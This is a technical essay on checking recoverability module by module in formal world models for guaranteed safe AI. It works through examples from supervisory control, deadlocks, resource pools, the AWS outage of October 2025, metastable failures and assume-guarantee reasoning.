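# Checking recoverability module by module in a world model

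## Recoverability and world models built from modules

A system that changes over time is recoverable if, whatever has happened so far, some course of events still leads back to an acceptable condition. Power grid operators, for example, accept that lines trip and generators fail, but they cannot accept a condition from which nobody can restart the grid. Control engineers have studied recoverability since the 1980s, mostly in factories and other machinery. It also matters to some AI safety research, which tries to prove what an AI system can and cannot do to the world by using a mathematical model of that world. People will probably build such models from parts and would like to check the parts one at a time. This is difficult for recoverability because a system can be unrecoverable even when each of its parts is recoverable.

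### Guaranteed safe AI and its world models

This research is called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or, if no proof is available, a bound on the probability that it does not. The paper's rationale is that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain, and that test results carry over only to conditions resembling the test. Because the guarantee is relative to the world model, it does not establish how far the result holds in the real world.

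In machine learning, "world model" usually means an agent's internal simulator, which it uses to plan. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) calls this the textbook definition. In guaranteed safe AI, the term means the description that the verifier works on, whether a person or a machine wrote it. One model can fit both definitions. *World-Time Compute* writes its world models as readable programs, which people can check for coherence directly, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction on which verification can run.

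Large world models will probably be written in pieces. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using approximate models as modules of one another, much as science treats a fluid as made of molecules and the molecules as made of atoms. They also expect rigour to vary within a single model, with strong models of engineered parts and weaker ones of social life. Modules also let people divide the work. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, and Dalrymple (2024), in *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report*, described its aim as a language in which stakeholders, domain experts and AI assistants formalise models together. Although the programme has since changed course in other respects, Ammann kept this aim in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, arguing that real systems mix discrete control with continuous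 dynamics and predictable computation with random surroundings, and that committing to any one existing formalism would rule out too many of them. The intended applications range from electricity dispatch to vaccine supply chains. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees next to methods for building systems from smaller verified components. These are still plans, and they leave open whether the assembled models will be checkable.

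### States, moves and modules

The simplest world models are finite. Such a model has a set of states, one or more of which are initial, and a set of moves, each of which leads from one state to another and is labeled with an event. A state is reachable if some sequence of moves leads to it from an initial state. The recovery set is the set of states that count as recovered. The modeler chooses this set based on what they want, and the moves do not determine it.

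A module is a part of a world model with its own states and transitions. For example, a world model might have two modules, a pump and a repair crew. The pump is either running or failed. The event *fail* takes it from running to failed, and *repair* takes it back. The crew is either free or away. The event *leave* takes it from free to away, and *return* takes it back. When the crew is free, it can also carry out *repair*, and it stays free afterward. The two modules share the event *repair*, while every other event belongs to only one of them.

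Synchronous composition is the rule for running the two together. Pilbrow and Malik, in *An Algorithm for Compositional Nonblocking Verification Using Special Events*, give the usual definition. A state of the composition G ‖ H is a pair (x, y), with x a state of G and y a state of H. If an event belongs to both modules, it happens only when both have a move for it, and then both move at once. If it belongs to one module only, that module moves and the other stays put. So the crew can leave at any time it is free, whatever the pump is doing, but *repair* needs a failed pump and a free crew in the same moment. The whole has four states, all reachable from the first:

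| State of the whole | Moves out of it |
|---|---|
| running, free | *fail* to (failed, free); *leave* to (running, away) |
| running, away | *fail* to (failed, away); *return* to (running, free) |
| failed, free | *repair* to (running, free); *leave* to (failed, away) |
| failed, away | *return* to (failed, free) |

The rule extends to any number of modules. As *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) notes, the order of composition affects only the order in which the components of a state appear. One can therefore pick any module and treat the composition of all the others as its environment. A shared resource can also be modeled as a module. A single crane, for example, has the states "idle" and "in use", and it shares its events for taking and releasing with the modules that need it.

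### The definition

Computation tree logic, CTL for short, is a formal language for statements about branching futures. In CTL, recoverability is the formula

AG EF recovered

where "recovered" is true in exactly the states of the recovery set. The letters come in pairs, the first of each pair ranging over paths and the second over moments on a path. A means "on every path from here" and G "at every moment of it", so that AG, evaluated at the start, takes in every reachable state. E means "on at least one path from here" and F "at some moment of it", the present moment included. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2023) put the formula in plain words: wherever the system can get to, it can get from there to a state with the desired property.

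Suppose the recovery set of the example contains only the state (running, free). One *repair* leads back to it from (failed, free), and one *return* leads back from (running, away). From (failed, away), a *return* followed by a *repair* leads back. The model is therefore recoverable.

Watching the system run cannot establish recoverability. *Temporal logic, CTL* (Tripakis, 2019) uses "it is possible to recover from any fault" as an example of a property that one run alone does not settle. If we delete the *repair* move from the pump model, every endless run of the reduced model is also a run of the original, so any condition that holds for every run of the original still holds for every run of the reduced model. Yet the reduced model is no longer recoverable, because a failed pump stays failed. No condition on individual runs is therefore equivalent to recoverability. The example also shows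 that removing behaviour from a system can destroy recoverability, although it cannot make the system violate a condition that all its runs satisfied before.

### Properties that resemble it

In formal methods, "safety" refers only to properties such as never reaching a bad state. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) calls a system safe when no sequence of events leads from an initial state to a forbidden one. Recoverability neither implies this nor follows from it. If (failed, away) is forbidden, the pump model is unsafe, even though it can recover from that state in two moves. If *fail* and *return* are removed, the pump never fails, so the model never enters the forbidden state, but it can never get back to (running, free) once the crew has left. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more loosely, for the most important specifications of correct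 behaviour, and they allow specifications in temporal logic, so recoverability can serve as a safety specification in their sense.

A stronger requirement is that the system always does recover, written AG AF recovered, with "on every path" in place of "on some path". The pump model fails this requirement because, after a breakdown, the crew can keep returning and leaving without ever repairing the pump. The difference matters for controller design. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) shows that if any controller can enforce a formula of the form AG EF q, where q is a plain condition on states, then there is a single most permissive one, which blocks only the moves it must. The construction starts from the states with no path to q, adds the states from which the controller cannot avoid them, and repeats until there are none left to add. The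 controller then blocks every move into that set. If the requirement is instead that the system must eventually reach q, there may be no most permissive controller. In the paper's example, the system can oscillate between two states before moving on to the goal. A controller may allow ten oscillations or a thousand, and each higher limit is more permissive, but a controller with no limit lets the system oscillate for ever and never reach the goal.

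Recoverability is also weaker than the claim that one agent can force recovery whatever the others do. That claim concerns a game. In reactive synthesis, the branch of computer science that derives programs from specifications, a correct system is a winning strategy against every behaviour of its environment. Suppose an AI system runs the pump and people staff the crew. The AI system has no move that brings an absent crew back, so it cannot force recovery, and the model is recoverable all the same. (The crew could force it, provided its moves get their turn.)

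Under the plain definition, a way back counts even if it needs a helpful choice from every module along the path, including modules that represent people or chance. The definition therefore needs care where a model describes human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling such behaviour with nondeterminism. The model specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to validate the specification for every behaviour in the set. If one of those behaviours is a crew that never returns, the pump is not recoverable under it. If the modeller instead writes *return* as one possible move of the crew module, as in the table, the check passes with the same crew, because the formula requires only one path on which the crew comes back. Ehlers and colleagues describe the same distinction in connection with work by Madhusudan from 2001: a formula that begins with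 E may hold in an environment that offers all its moves and fail in a more restrictive one.

A pass therefore guarantees little. A failure is serious, however, because when AG EF recovered is false, the system can reach a state from which it cannot recover even with full cooperation. Both stronger properties then fail too, since each requires a path to recovery.

### The same property under the name of nonblocking

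Supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham founded in 1987, studies machines modelled as automata that share events, together with a supervisor that can disable some of those events but cannot force any to happen. Some states are "marked", which usually means that the system has completed a task there. A system is nonblocking if every reachable state has a path to a marked state. If the marked states are the recovery set, this is the definition of recoverability. Ehlers and colleagues use AG EF q to translate the supervisory control problem into temporal logic. Results on checking nonblocking therefore apply to recoverability in finite world models.

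Their running example, a coffee machine, shows how little the property requires. The machine waits in a marked state until someone presses the button. It then grinds and brews any number of times, in any order, until it delivers the cup and goes back to waiting. It is nonblocking even though it could grind for ever, because delivery always remains possible. A system blocks either through deadlock, where it is stuck in an unmarked state with no moves, or through livelock, where it keeps moving within a group of states that it cannot leave and that contains no marked state.

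Two differences in convention matter when carrying results between temporal logic and supervisory control. Temporal logic normally requires every state to have a move out of it, while supervisory control allows a system to stop. Adding a do-nothing move at each dead end removes this difference. Pilbrow and Malik also represent marking by a termination event that all modules share, so the whole system is in a marked state only when every module is. Some recovery sets can't be expressed by marking each existing module separately. For example, no choice of marked states for each of two pumps expresses "at least one of the two pumps is running". To express it, the modeller can add a small module that follows both pumps and marks the right combinations, and let every other module mark all of its states.

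### Checking the whole model directly

For a finite model, a direct check always gives the right answer. It builds the synchronous composition of all the modules by following every move from the initial states. It then searches backwards from the recovery set, repeatedly adding every state that has a move into the set, until there are no new states to add. If a reachable state remains outside the set, the model is not recoverable, and that state is a witness. In the pump model, the search starts from (running, free), adds (failed, free) and (running, away) in the first round and (failed, away) in the second, and the set then contains every reachable state.

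The search itself is cheap. Pilbrow and Malik put its worst-case time in proportion to the number of moves in the composition. The trouble is the size of the composition. Modules of 10 states each give up to 10 × 10 × … × 10 combinations, or 10ⁿ for n modules, while the descriptions that people write grow only by 10 states per module. At a billion states a second, the time needed just to visit each state once grows as follows:

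| Modules | States written down | States of the whole, at most | Time to visit each once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 1,000 | a microsecond |
| 9 | 90 | 10⁹ | a second |
| 12 | 120 | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 15 | 150 | 10¹⁵ | 12 days |
| 20 | 200 | 10²⁰ | about 3,200 years |

Memory runs out sooner, since storing a single bit for each state of the fifteen-module model takes 125 terabytes. These figures are upper bounds, because shared events often make many combinations of states unreachable. Symbolic model checking, which stores large sets of states as compact formulas instead of listing them, has also extended the direct check to considerably larger models. Neither helps with every model, and twenty modules of ten states each would be a very small description of an electricity grid or a supply chain.

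The direct check also has to restart its search whenever a team changes one module, because that changes the composition. This conflicts with Ammann's goal of an infrastructure in which new facts do not force a fresh check of everything already stored.

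## How recoverable parts can make an unrecoverable whole

A faster method is to check each module by itself and accept the whole if every module passes. For twenty modules of ten states each, that means searching 200 states instead of up to 10²⁰. This works when modules share no events, but when they do, every module can pass while the whole fails. This happens in a few ordinary ways that a modeller can learn to recognise.

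### Modules that share no events

If every module is recoverable alone and no event belongs to more than one module, then the whole is recoverable. Masopust (2017), in *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*, states this result and calls it well known. In any state that the whole can reach, each module is in a state that it could also have reached by itself, so it has a path to its own recovery set. The modules can follow these paths one at a time. Since each step involves only one module, the other modules can't block it, and it doesn't change their states. When every module has reached its recovery set, the whole has recovered.

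The argument assumes that the whole counts as recovered exactly when every module is in its own recovery set. It also requires a strict reading of "no shared events". Two jobs that use the same pool of memory may share no events with each other, but each shares events with the module that represents the pool, and they can interfere with each other through it.

### Out of step

Modules that are each recoverable can form an unrecoverable whole even if they share only one event. Suppose two heaters share a button, and the event *press* switches each heater from on to off or from off to on. A heater counts as recovered when it is off. Each heater passes its own check, since one press turns it off if it is on. But if one heater starts on and the other off, each press just swaps them. The pair then has two reachable states, and neither has a path to (off, off). The system never deadlocks, because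 the button always works, and each heater is off after every other press.

The step that returns one heater to its home state takes the other out of its home state, which could not happen if the heaters shared no events. If both heaters had started on, a single press would have recovered the pair. Whether the pair is recoverable therefore depends on the combination of starting states, which can't be determined by checking one heater alone. Giving either heater a private off switch would also make the pair recoverable.

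The pattern is hard to spot when there are many modules. If one module returns to its home state every 2 ticks of a shared clock and another every 3, they are home together once every 6 ticks, wherever they start. If the periods are 2 and 4, they may never be home together. Masopust showed that for an arbitrary number of modules that share a single event, such as the tick of a clock, deciding whether the whole is nonblocking is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case. The proof turns a logic formula into modules that cycle with different periods, so that they are all home at some tick exactly when the formula can be satisfied. If the modules may share any number of events, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which most experts believe is harder. The problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of modules is fixed, so the difficulty comes from adding modules.

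### Circular wait

Two processes, P and Q, each need two locks. P takes lock 1 and then lock 2, Q takes lock 2 and then lock 1, and each releases both when it finishes. The whole system has recovered when neither process holds a lock. Each process passes the recoverability check when run alone, because it takes both locks, finishes and releases them.

The state (p, q) gives the number of locks that P and Q hold. Together, P and Q can reach six states: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The other combinations would need more than two locks. P and Q can return to (0, 0) from every reachable state except (1, 1). There, P holds lock 1 and waits for lock 2, while Q holds lock 2 and waits for lock 1, so neither can move.

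Testing can easily miss this state, because it arises only if one process takes its first lock after the other has taken its first but before it takes its second. Either of two changes repairs the model. If both processes must take lock 1 first, they can never reach a state in which each holds one lock. If a process may release its first lock before taking its second, they can still reach (1, 1), but they can also get back from it.

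### A shared pool

The same problem arises with quantities as with single items like locks. A pool holds 10 units of some resource. Job A needs 8 units to finish and job B needs 7. Each job takes one unit at a time and holds its units until it finishes, then returns them all. Either job can always finish if it has the pool to itself, so each passes the recoverability check when tested alone.

Let a and b be the numbers of units that A and B hold. The possible states are the pairs with a from 0 to 8, b from 0 to 7, and a + b at most 10. Those ranges give 9 × 8 = 72 pairs, but 15 of them add up to more than 10, leaving 57 possible states. The jobs can reach all 57, since A can take its a units first and B can then take its b units.

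Job A can finish next if B leaves it 8 units, which requires 10 − b ≥ 8, or b ≤ 2. Once A returns its units, B can use the whole pool and finish too. Similarly, B can finish next if 10 − a ≥ 7, or a ≤ 3, and A can then follow. In the remaining states, a ≥ 4 and b ≥ 3, so neither job can finish. Units come back only when a job finishes, so neither holding can ever shrink, and there is no return from these states.

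| Units held by A | Possible holdings of B | Number of states | Holdings of B with no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 to 7 | 32 | none |
| 4 | 0 to 6 | 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 0 to 5 | 6 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 6 | 0 to 4 | 5 | 3, 4 |
| 7 | 0 to 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 to 2 | 3 | none |

Only four of the ten states in the last column, those with a + b = 10, are deadlocks. In the other six, the jobs can still take free units, although deadlock is already certain. From (4, 3), for example, three more moves pass before anything stops, so a monitor that checks for stuck jobs would raise the alarm three moves too late.

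The threshold of 4 for job A comes from B's need of 7, which A's own model does not contain, so a check of A alone would not reveal it, however careful. In general, with needs p and q and a pool of N units, the states with no return are those with a > N − q and b > N − p. The smallest of these uses 2N − p − q + 2 units, which fits into the pool only if p + q ≥ N + 2. For these two jobs, a pool of 14 units would have no such state, and a pool of 13 would have exactly one, (7, 6).

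With a pool of 10 units, some moves have to be blocked instead. Blocking eight is enough. These are the moves where A draws its fourth unit while B holds 3 or more, and where B draws its third while A holds 4 or more. A contract that lets only the holder of a single token draw units is cruder but also works. Bandwidth and hospital beds can behave like the pool when users keep what they have while they wait for more. Controllers that share an actuator have a related problem.

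### Circular restart

Two services, X and Y, can each crash at any time. X reads its settings from Y, so it can restart only while Y is running, and Y can restart only while X is running. A check of X alone passes because nothing in X's model prevents a restart. The pair can recover from any single crash, but if the second service crashes before the first is back, both are down and neither can restart.

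Unlike in the circular wait, neither service is holding a resource. The dependency is also invisible in normal operation, because a service already running may not need the other. Power stations that need electricity from the grid to start up have the same weakness. The fix is to give at least one of the two services a way to start without the other.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Real outages are messier than these patterns. On October 19, 2025, at 11:48 PM Pacific time, customers of Amazon's cloud business AWS lost their connection to the database service DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the fault arose from the interaction between redundant copies of one program, called Enactors. Each Enactor writes the latest plan of server addresses into the internet's naming system. After an unusual delay, one Enactor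 overwrote a new plan with a much older one, which another Enactor then deleted while clearing out old plans. The deletion emptied the database's address record and left an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply any later plan, so engineers had to correct it by hand. A model of this system would fail the recoverability check at this state unless it included the engineers as a module.

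The outage also involved a little circular restart. AWS mentions that an early fix repaired internal tools required for the rest of the recovery, so the outage had apparently disabled some of what the engineers needed to end it.

By 2:25 AM the DynamoDB database was reachable again, but EC2, which rents out virtual machines, did not recover with it. EC2's server manager maintains a lease on every physical server through regular checks that depend on the database. Leases had been lapsing for more than two hours. When the manager tried to re-establish them, there were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and it queued further attempts. AWS describes this as "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 AM, after trying other measures, engineers throttled the incoming work and began restarting selected hosts, which cleared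 the queues. By 5:28 AM the manager had leases on all the servers.

### Metastable failures

The EC2 part of the outage fits what software engineers call a metastable failure, in which a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad condition and the system's own behaviour keeps it there after the shock is over. The standard example is a retry storm. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server that handles an average of 10 requests a second, with clients that send 9.5. A client that has waited nine seconds sends its request again, up to three times. After a 200-second spike of 20 requests a second, the load returned to 9.5, but the retries kept the queue full for the remaining 600 seconds of the simulation. When they cut the load to 8 after the spike, the queue cleared quickly.

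A recoverability check would pass this system. Alvaro and colleagues also modelled it as a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state, and proved that a full queue drains with probability one, so a way back always exists. But the expected recovery time rises steeply once the queue has room for more than about 75 requests. For two servers in series, modelled on an industrial service, they used the chain's mixing time, which is how long it takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, as a stand-in for recovery time. They computed it to be 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, which is hardly better than no recovery for anyone waiting for the service.

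The cause is again the coupling between components. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives each component a "potential", a number that is zero exactly in the component's good states and that its own actions never raise. The server's potential is the number of waiting requests beyond what it can handle in one step, and the clients' potential is the number of unanswered requests above a threshold. Each component brings its potential down to zero if its surroundings behave well. An action is destabilising if it can raise a neighbour's potential, or fail to lower it when it is above zero. A metastable fault is a cycle of components in which each has a destabilising action on the next. In the retry storm, the clients' retries lengthen the server's queue, and the server spends its time answering retries of requests it has already served, which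 does not reduce the number of unanswered requests.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that a metastable failure requires such a cycle. The theorem covers components that can stabilise together in principle, and whose simultaneous actions have the same effect as taking those actions in some order. The cycle alone doesn't guarantee a failure, because the order of events also matters. If the server answers original requests before retries, the system settles down even though the cycle remains. The paper compares this with deadlock, which also comes from cyclic dependencies and which schedulers can avoid with the Banker's algorithm. That algorithm refuses a request if granting it would lead to a state like the ten in the pool.

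Their main case study resembles the two heaters. On a large gaming platform, a cluster manager put servers to sleep when they stopped sending regular signals, and woke others to replace them. After some servers crashed, the remaining ones were too overloaded to send their signals on time, so the manager put them to sleep too. Sleep commands took effect sooner than wake commands, so each new group of servers was overloaded when it woke and missed its signals in turn. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed ones recovered. In a model of the cluster, Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that the oscillation stops if the manager delays each sleep command until the pending wake-ups have taken effect. The proof does not depend on why the servers missed their signals.

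Another incident they recount shows how a modeller can miss a coupling entirely. An air conditioning failure overheated a processor, and a thermal manager put the machine to sleep. A load balancer then treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. The load balancer and the thermal manager interacted through temperature, so a model without a temperature variable would have shown them as unconnected, and they would have passed the rule for modules without shared events.

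### A partner can repair a module

A module that is unrecoverable by itself can also be part of a recoverable whole. Suppose a machine can be idle, busy or jammed. It can start, finish and, while busy, *overfill*, which jams it permanently, so the machine by itself is unrecoverable. If it is combined with a guard that shares the event *overfill* but has no transition for it in any state, the event can never happen. The machine then never jams, and the whole is recoverable. Supervisory control theory is largely about computing such guards.

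The guard can help only by keeping the machine out of "jammed". Synchronous composition can remove moves from a module but cannot add any, so each path of the whole system, with the other modules' private events left out, is also a path of the machine. If the machine has no path out of "jammed" by itself, it has none when combined with other modules. Pilbrow and Malik make the general point that if one component is in a blocking state, the entire system is too. A module check that fails is therefore still useful, because it lists the states that the rest of the system has to keep the module out of. If the module can enter any of them within the whole system, the system is not recoverable.

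In modular supervisor design, engineers compute a separate supervisor for each requirement, and each one keeps the machinery nonblocking on its own. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* notes that the supervisors may still block when they run together, in which case engineers can compute a coordinator to resolve the conflict.

### Combined capabilities of AI agents

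In work on AI agents, the best-known form of this worry is about what combining agents makes possible. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models an agent as a set of capabilities, with rules by which some capabilities together produce another. The central theorem is that two sets can each be unable to produce a forbidden capability while their union can produce it. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and the forbidden f, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe, but combining the two agents makes f reachable.

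The theorem is about reaching a forbidden goal, not directly about losing the ability to recover. In Spera's model, an agent never loses a capability it has gained, so nothing gets used up or locked, and neither the circular wait nor the pool can occur. Combining agents in that model only adds possibilities, whereas synchronous composition removes them. Spera also acknowledges that the underlying observation is old, and points to logic programming, Petri nets (a formalism for concurrent processes) and decades of security research on how attackers combine harmless-looking permissions.

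The paper's count of tool-use traces is newer and covers 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks in which AI agents use several tools. In 383 of them, or 42.6 percent, at least one step needed two or more earlier results jointly. The share was 47.4 percent in ToolBench and 36.5 percent in TaskBench. An automated rule identified many of these dependencies, and Spera acknowledges that it may count too many or too few. The figure suggests that steps with joint prerequisites are common in agents' work. If the step that undoes a mistake is one of them, losing any one of its prerequisites prevents the recovery, but nobody has counted how often that happens.

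### Looking for cycles

Modellers can search for dangerous couplings without building the composition. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis* starts from a common practice in infrastructure engineering, where components share no events and interact only through rules of the form "this event needs that condition on other components". Modellers can draw these rules as a graph, with an arrow between two components wherever an event of one depends on the state of the other. If the graph has no cycles and the model meets some further requirements that are easy to check, the whole is guaranteed to be nonblocking. If there are cycles, only the components on them need further analysis.

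The pump and the repair crew show why this works. The pump's repair needs a free crew, but the crew's movements do not depend on the pump. The crew can therefore always go where the pump needs it, and go home once the pump has recovered. The components in a chain of dependencies can be recovered in the same order, starting with the one that nothing else depends on and ending with the one that depends on nothing. X and Y need each other to restart, so neither can be recovered first.

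A cycle in the graph is a reason to look closer, but it does not prove that recovery is impossible. Jobs A and B can each end up waiting for the other's units whether the pool has 10 units or 14, so the graph is the same in both cases. But with 14 units they never wait for each other at the same time, and recovery is possible from every state.

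## Why the usual assume-guarantee rule does not work for recoverability

To learn whether a cycle in the dependency graph is harmful, an engineer has to examine how its modules behave together, but composing them brings back the problem of size. Software verification usually avoids this with assume-guarantee reasoning. The engineer checks one module together with a short assumption about its environment, then checks separately that the environment fits the assumption. This works for properties such as never reaching a bad state, but a system can pass both checks and still be unable to recover.

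### The two-module rule

Suppose that modules M1 and M2 should together satisfy a property P. The engineer picks an assumption A, which is itself a small module with the same events as M2. The rule has two premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: M1 ‖ A satisfies P.
- Premise 2: M2 behaves within A, which means that A can produce every sequence of events that M2 can produce.
- Conclusion: M1 ‖ M2 satisfies P.

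In the circular wait, for example, M1 could be the first process together with the two locks, and P the requirement that the processes never hold one lock each. A could be a process that takes lock 1 before lock 2 and releases both at once. This A has only three states, even if M2 is a program with thousands. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (Frenkel, Grumberg and colleagues, 2022) points out that an engineer who replaces M2 can reuse A and only has to check that the new module behaves within it too.

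*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2013) treats a safety property as a set of permitted event sequences, which makes the proof short. If M1 ‖ M2 can produce a sequence, then M1 can produce the part made up of M1's events, and M2 can produce the part made up of M2's events. By premise 2, A can also produce M2's part. Synchronous composition allows exactly the sequences that both components allow, so M1 ‖ A can produce the original sequence. By premise 1, P permits it.

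The last step applies a fact about M1 ‖ A to M1 ‖ M2, which may produce fewer sequences. This is harmless for a safety property, because if all of a system's sequences are permitted, they are still all permitted after some are removed. But removing sequences may make a recoverable system unrecoverable, as happened when the pump model lost its *repair* move.

### A counterexample with three states

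Let M1 be a machine with the states "running", "failed" and "waiting", where only "running" counts as recovered. The event *fail* takes it from running to failed, *call* from failed to waiting, and *repair* from waiting back to running. While waiting, it can also make a do-nothing move, *wait*. It shares *call* and *repair* with a repair depot. The assumption A is a depot with one state, in which it can take part in both events. The real depot, M2, also has one state but can take part only in *call*, so *repair* never happens.

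| State of the machine | Moves with A | Moves with M2 |
|---|---|---|
| running | *fail* to failed | *fail* to failed |
| failed | *call* to waiting | *call* to waiting |
| waiting | *repair* to running; *wait* | *wait* |

Premise 1 holds because the machine with A can return to "running" from all three states. Premise 2 holds because M2 can produce only sequences of calls, and A can produce those too. Yet the machine with M2 can never leave "waiting", so the conclusion is false. M2 even passes a recoverability check on its own if its single state counts as recovered.

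A better choice of A would not help. Any assumption that admits a depot able to call and repair at any time also admits M2, because M2 produces a subset of that depot's sequences. For safety properties, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu describe a "weakest assumption" that a finite module's environment satisfies exactly when the whole system has property P, and they use a learning algorithm to approach it automatically. No set of permitted sequences can be such an assumption for this machine's recoverability.

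Comparing M2 with A more finely does not help either. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke, 2012) uses the same rule with simulation in place of sequences: A must be able to match each move of M2 and still be able to match whatever M2 does next. A simulates M2 here as well, but simulation, like the comparison of sequences, never requires M2 to match a move of A.

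Bisimulation requires matching in both directions and preserves every CTL formula. But A must then offer the same choices as M2 at every step, so it can no longer leave M2's behavior unspecified. The conflict preorder, from supervisory control theory, is a looser comparison that still preserves recoverability.

### Formulas about all paths

The rule is sound for far more than safety properties. *Model Checking and Modular Verification* (Grumberg and Long, 1994) defines ∀CTL\*, a large logic for which the rule works. Its formulas can use "on every path" but not "on some path". They can negate only basic statements about a state, because negating "on every path" would reintroduce "on some path". The logic contains all of linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard language for conditions on single runs.

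Grumberg and Long proved that if M′ simulates M, then every formula of this logic that is true of M′ is also true of M. They also proved that composition preserves simulation, so if A simulates M2, then M1 ‖ A simulates M1 ‖ M2. Together these give the two-module rule. Since any module simulates its composition with anything else, a formula that holds for one module also holds for every system containing it. Grumberg and Long dropped "on some path" from the logic specifically to get this last result. They could still express almost all the formulas they had met in practice. Their example of one they could not express is AG EF p, which is recoverability.

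The counterexample confirms that no ∀CTL\* formula is equivalent to recoverability. The machine with A simulates the machine with M2, so any ∀CTL\* formula that is true of the first is also true of the second, but recoverability is true only of the first. This strengthens the earlier observation that no condition on individual runs is equivalent to recoverability, because ∀CTL\* includes all the LTL conditions and many more.

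Adding behaviour can destroy recoverability too. If the machine gains a move into a fourth state with no exit, the original states still have their ways back, but the machine can now reach a state that has none. In AG EF recovered, the AG is sensitive to added moves and the EF to removed ones. An engineer therefore cannot replace a module with a description that only adds moves or one that only removes them.

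The rule can prove the stronger requirement AG AF recovered, that the system always does recover, because this requirement belongs to Grumberg and Long's logic. But many recoverable systems fail it, including the pump and its crew. It can also hold for the wrong reason, because "on every path" in this logic means on every endless path, and a state with no moves has none. Without its *wait* move, the machine stuck in "waiting" would satisfy AF recovered automatically. Giving every state a do-nothing move would prevent this, but a system could then idle for ever and fail the requirement, unless the engineer adds a fairness condition that excludes endless idling.

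The rule can still help check recoverability by proving safety properties, for example, that a guard keeps a machine out of its jammed state.

### Circular arguments

When two modules depend on each other, an engineer would like to assume that M2 works while checking M1, and that M1 works while checking M2. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives a general principle of this kind and describes its reasoning as circular. Whether such circular reasoning is sound depends on the property being checked.

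For safety properties, induction over time removes the circularity. Suppose each module has its property at any moment if the other has had its own property at all earlier moments. If either property ever failed, there would be a first moment of failure. Both properties held before that moment, so both must hold at that moment too, which is a contradiction. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, gives an example from a platform for fault-tolerant real-time systems. Its computers need synchronised clocks to agree on which of them are working, and they need that agreement to synchronise their clocks. But synchronisation in round t depends on the agreement in round t − 1, which depends on synchronisation in round t − 2, so each depends only on earlier rounds.

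A claim that something happens "eventually" has no first moment of failure, and here the circular argument can lead to a false conclusion. In Rushby's example, x and y both start at 0. One program waits until y is 1 and then sets x to 1, and the other waits until x is 1 and then sets y to 1. Each variable eventually becomes 1 if the other does. The naive circular rule lets us conclude from this that both eventually become 1, but the programs may wait for each other forever. Services X and Y have the same problem once both are down, because each can restart only while the other is running.

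McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, repaired the rule by writing the induction into the premises. In the two-module form that Rushby gives, the engineer proves for M1 that if P2 has held at every moment before t, then P1 holds at t, and proves the same for M2 with P1 and P2 exchanged. Together, these proofs imply that P1 and P2 always hold. The first moment has no earlier moments, so each module must establish its property there without relying on the other's. The two waiting programs fail this premise because neither can guarantee at the start that its variable will ever become 1.

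The repaired rule can still prove useful claims about "eventually". McMillan applied it to a processor that executes instructions out of order. An instruction finishes only if the results it needs arrive, which requires other instructions to finish. The instruction that produces a result always enters the processor at least one time step before the one that uses it, so the proof can take instructions in the order they enter. The proof took five model-checking runs and 3.2 seconds of computation, and it covers any number of registers and execution units.

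In *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000), Namjoshi and Trefler showed that several sound circular rules still cannot prove some true statements, typically statements about "eventually". Rushby points out in *Composing Safe Systems* (2011) that, in practice, teams that develop modules without knowing about each other would need luck or unusual foresight for their assumptions and guarantees to fit together.

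McMillan's rule does not settle recoverability either, because its formulas are in LTL. The rule can be used to prove that X and Y always restart, but LTL cannot express the claim that a restart always remains possible.

### May moves and must moves

The assumption in the counterexample stated only what the depot might do, while the machine's recovery depends on what the depot is certain to be able to do. A suitable description records both. Larsen and Thomsen introduced such descriptions in 1988 as "modal transition systems". *On the specification of modal systems* (2024) defines one as a set of states with two sets of moves, may moves and must moves, where every must move is also a may move. In an example from Křetínský's *Modal Transition Systems* (2014), a coffee machine may clean itself or accept a coin. Once it has accepted a coin, it must offer coffee and may offer tea as well. "Must"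 means that the move has to be available, but the customer doesn't have to choose coffee.

A module fits a description if one can pair its states with states of the description, beginning with the initial states, so that every pair meets three conditions:

- For each move of the module, the description has a may move with the same event, and the two moves lead to another pair.
- For each must move of the description, the module has a move with the same event, and again the two lead to another pair.
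- Both states count as recovered, or neither does.

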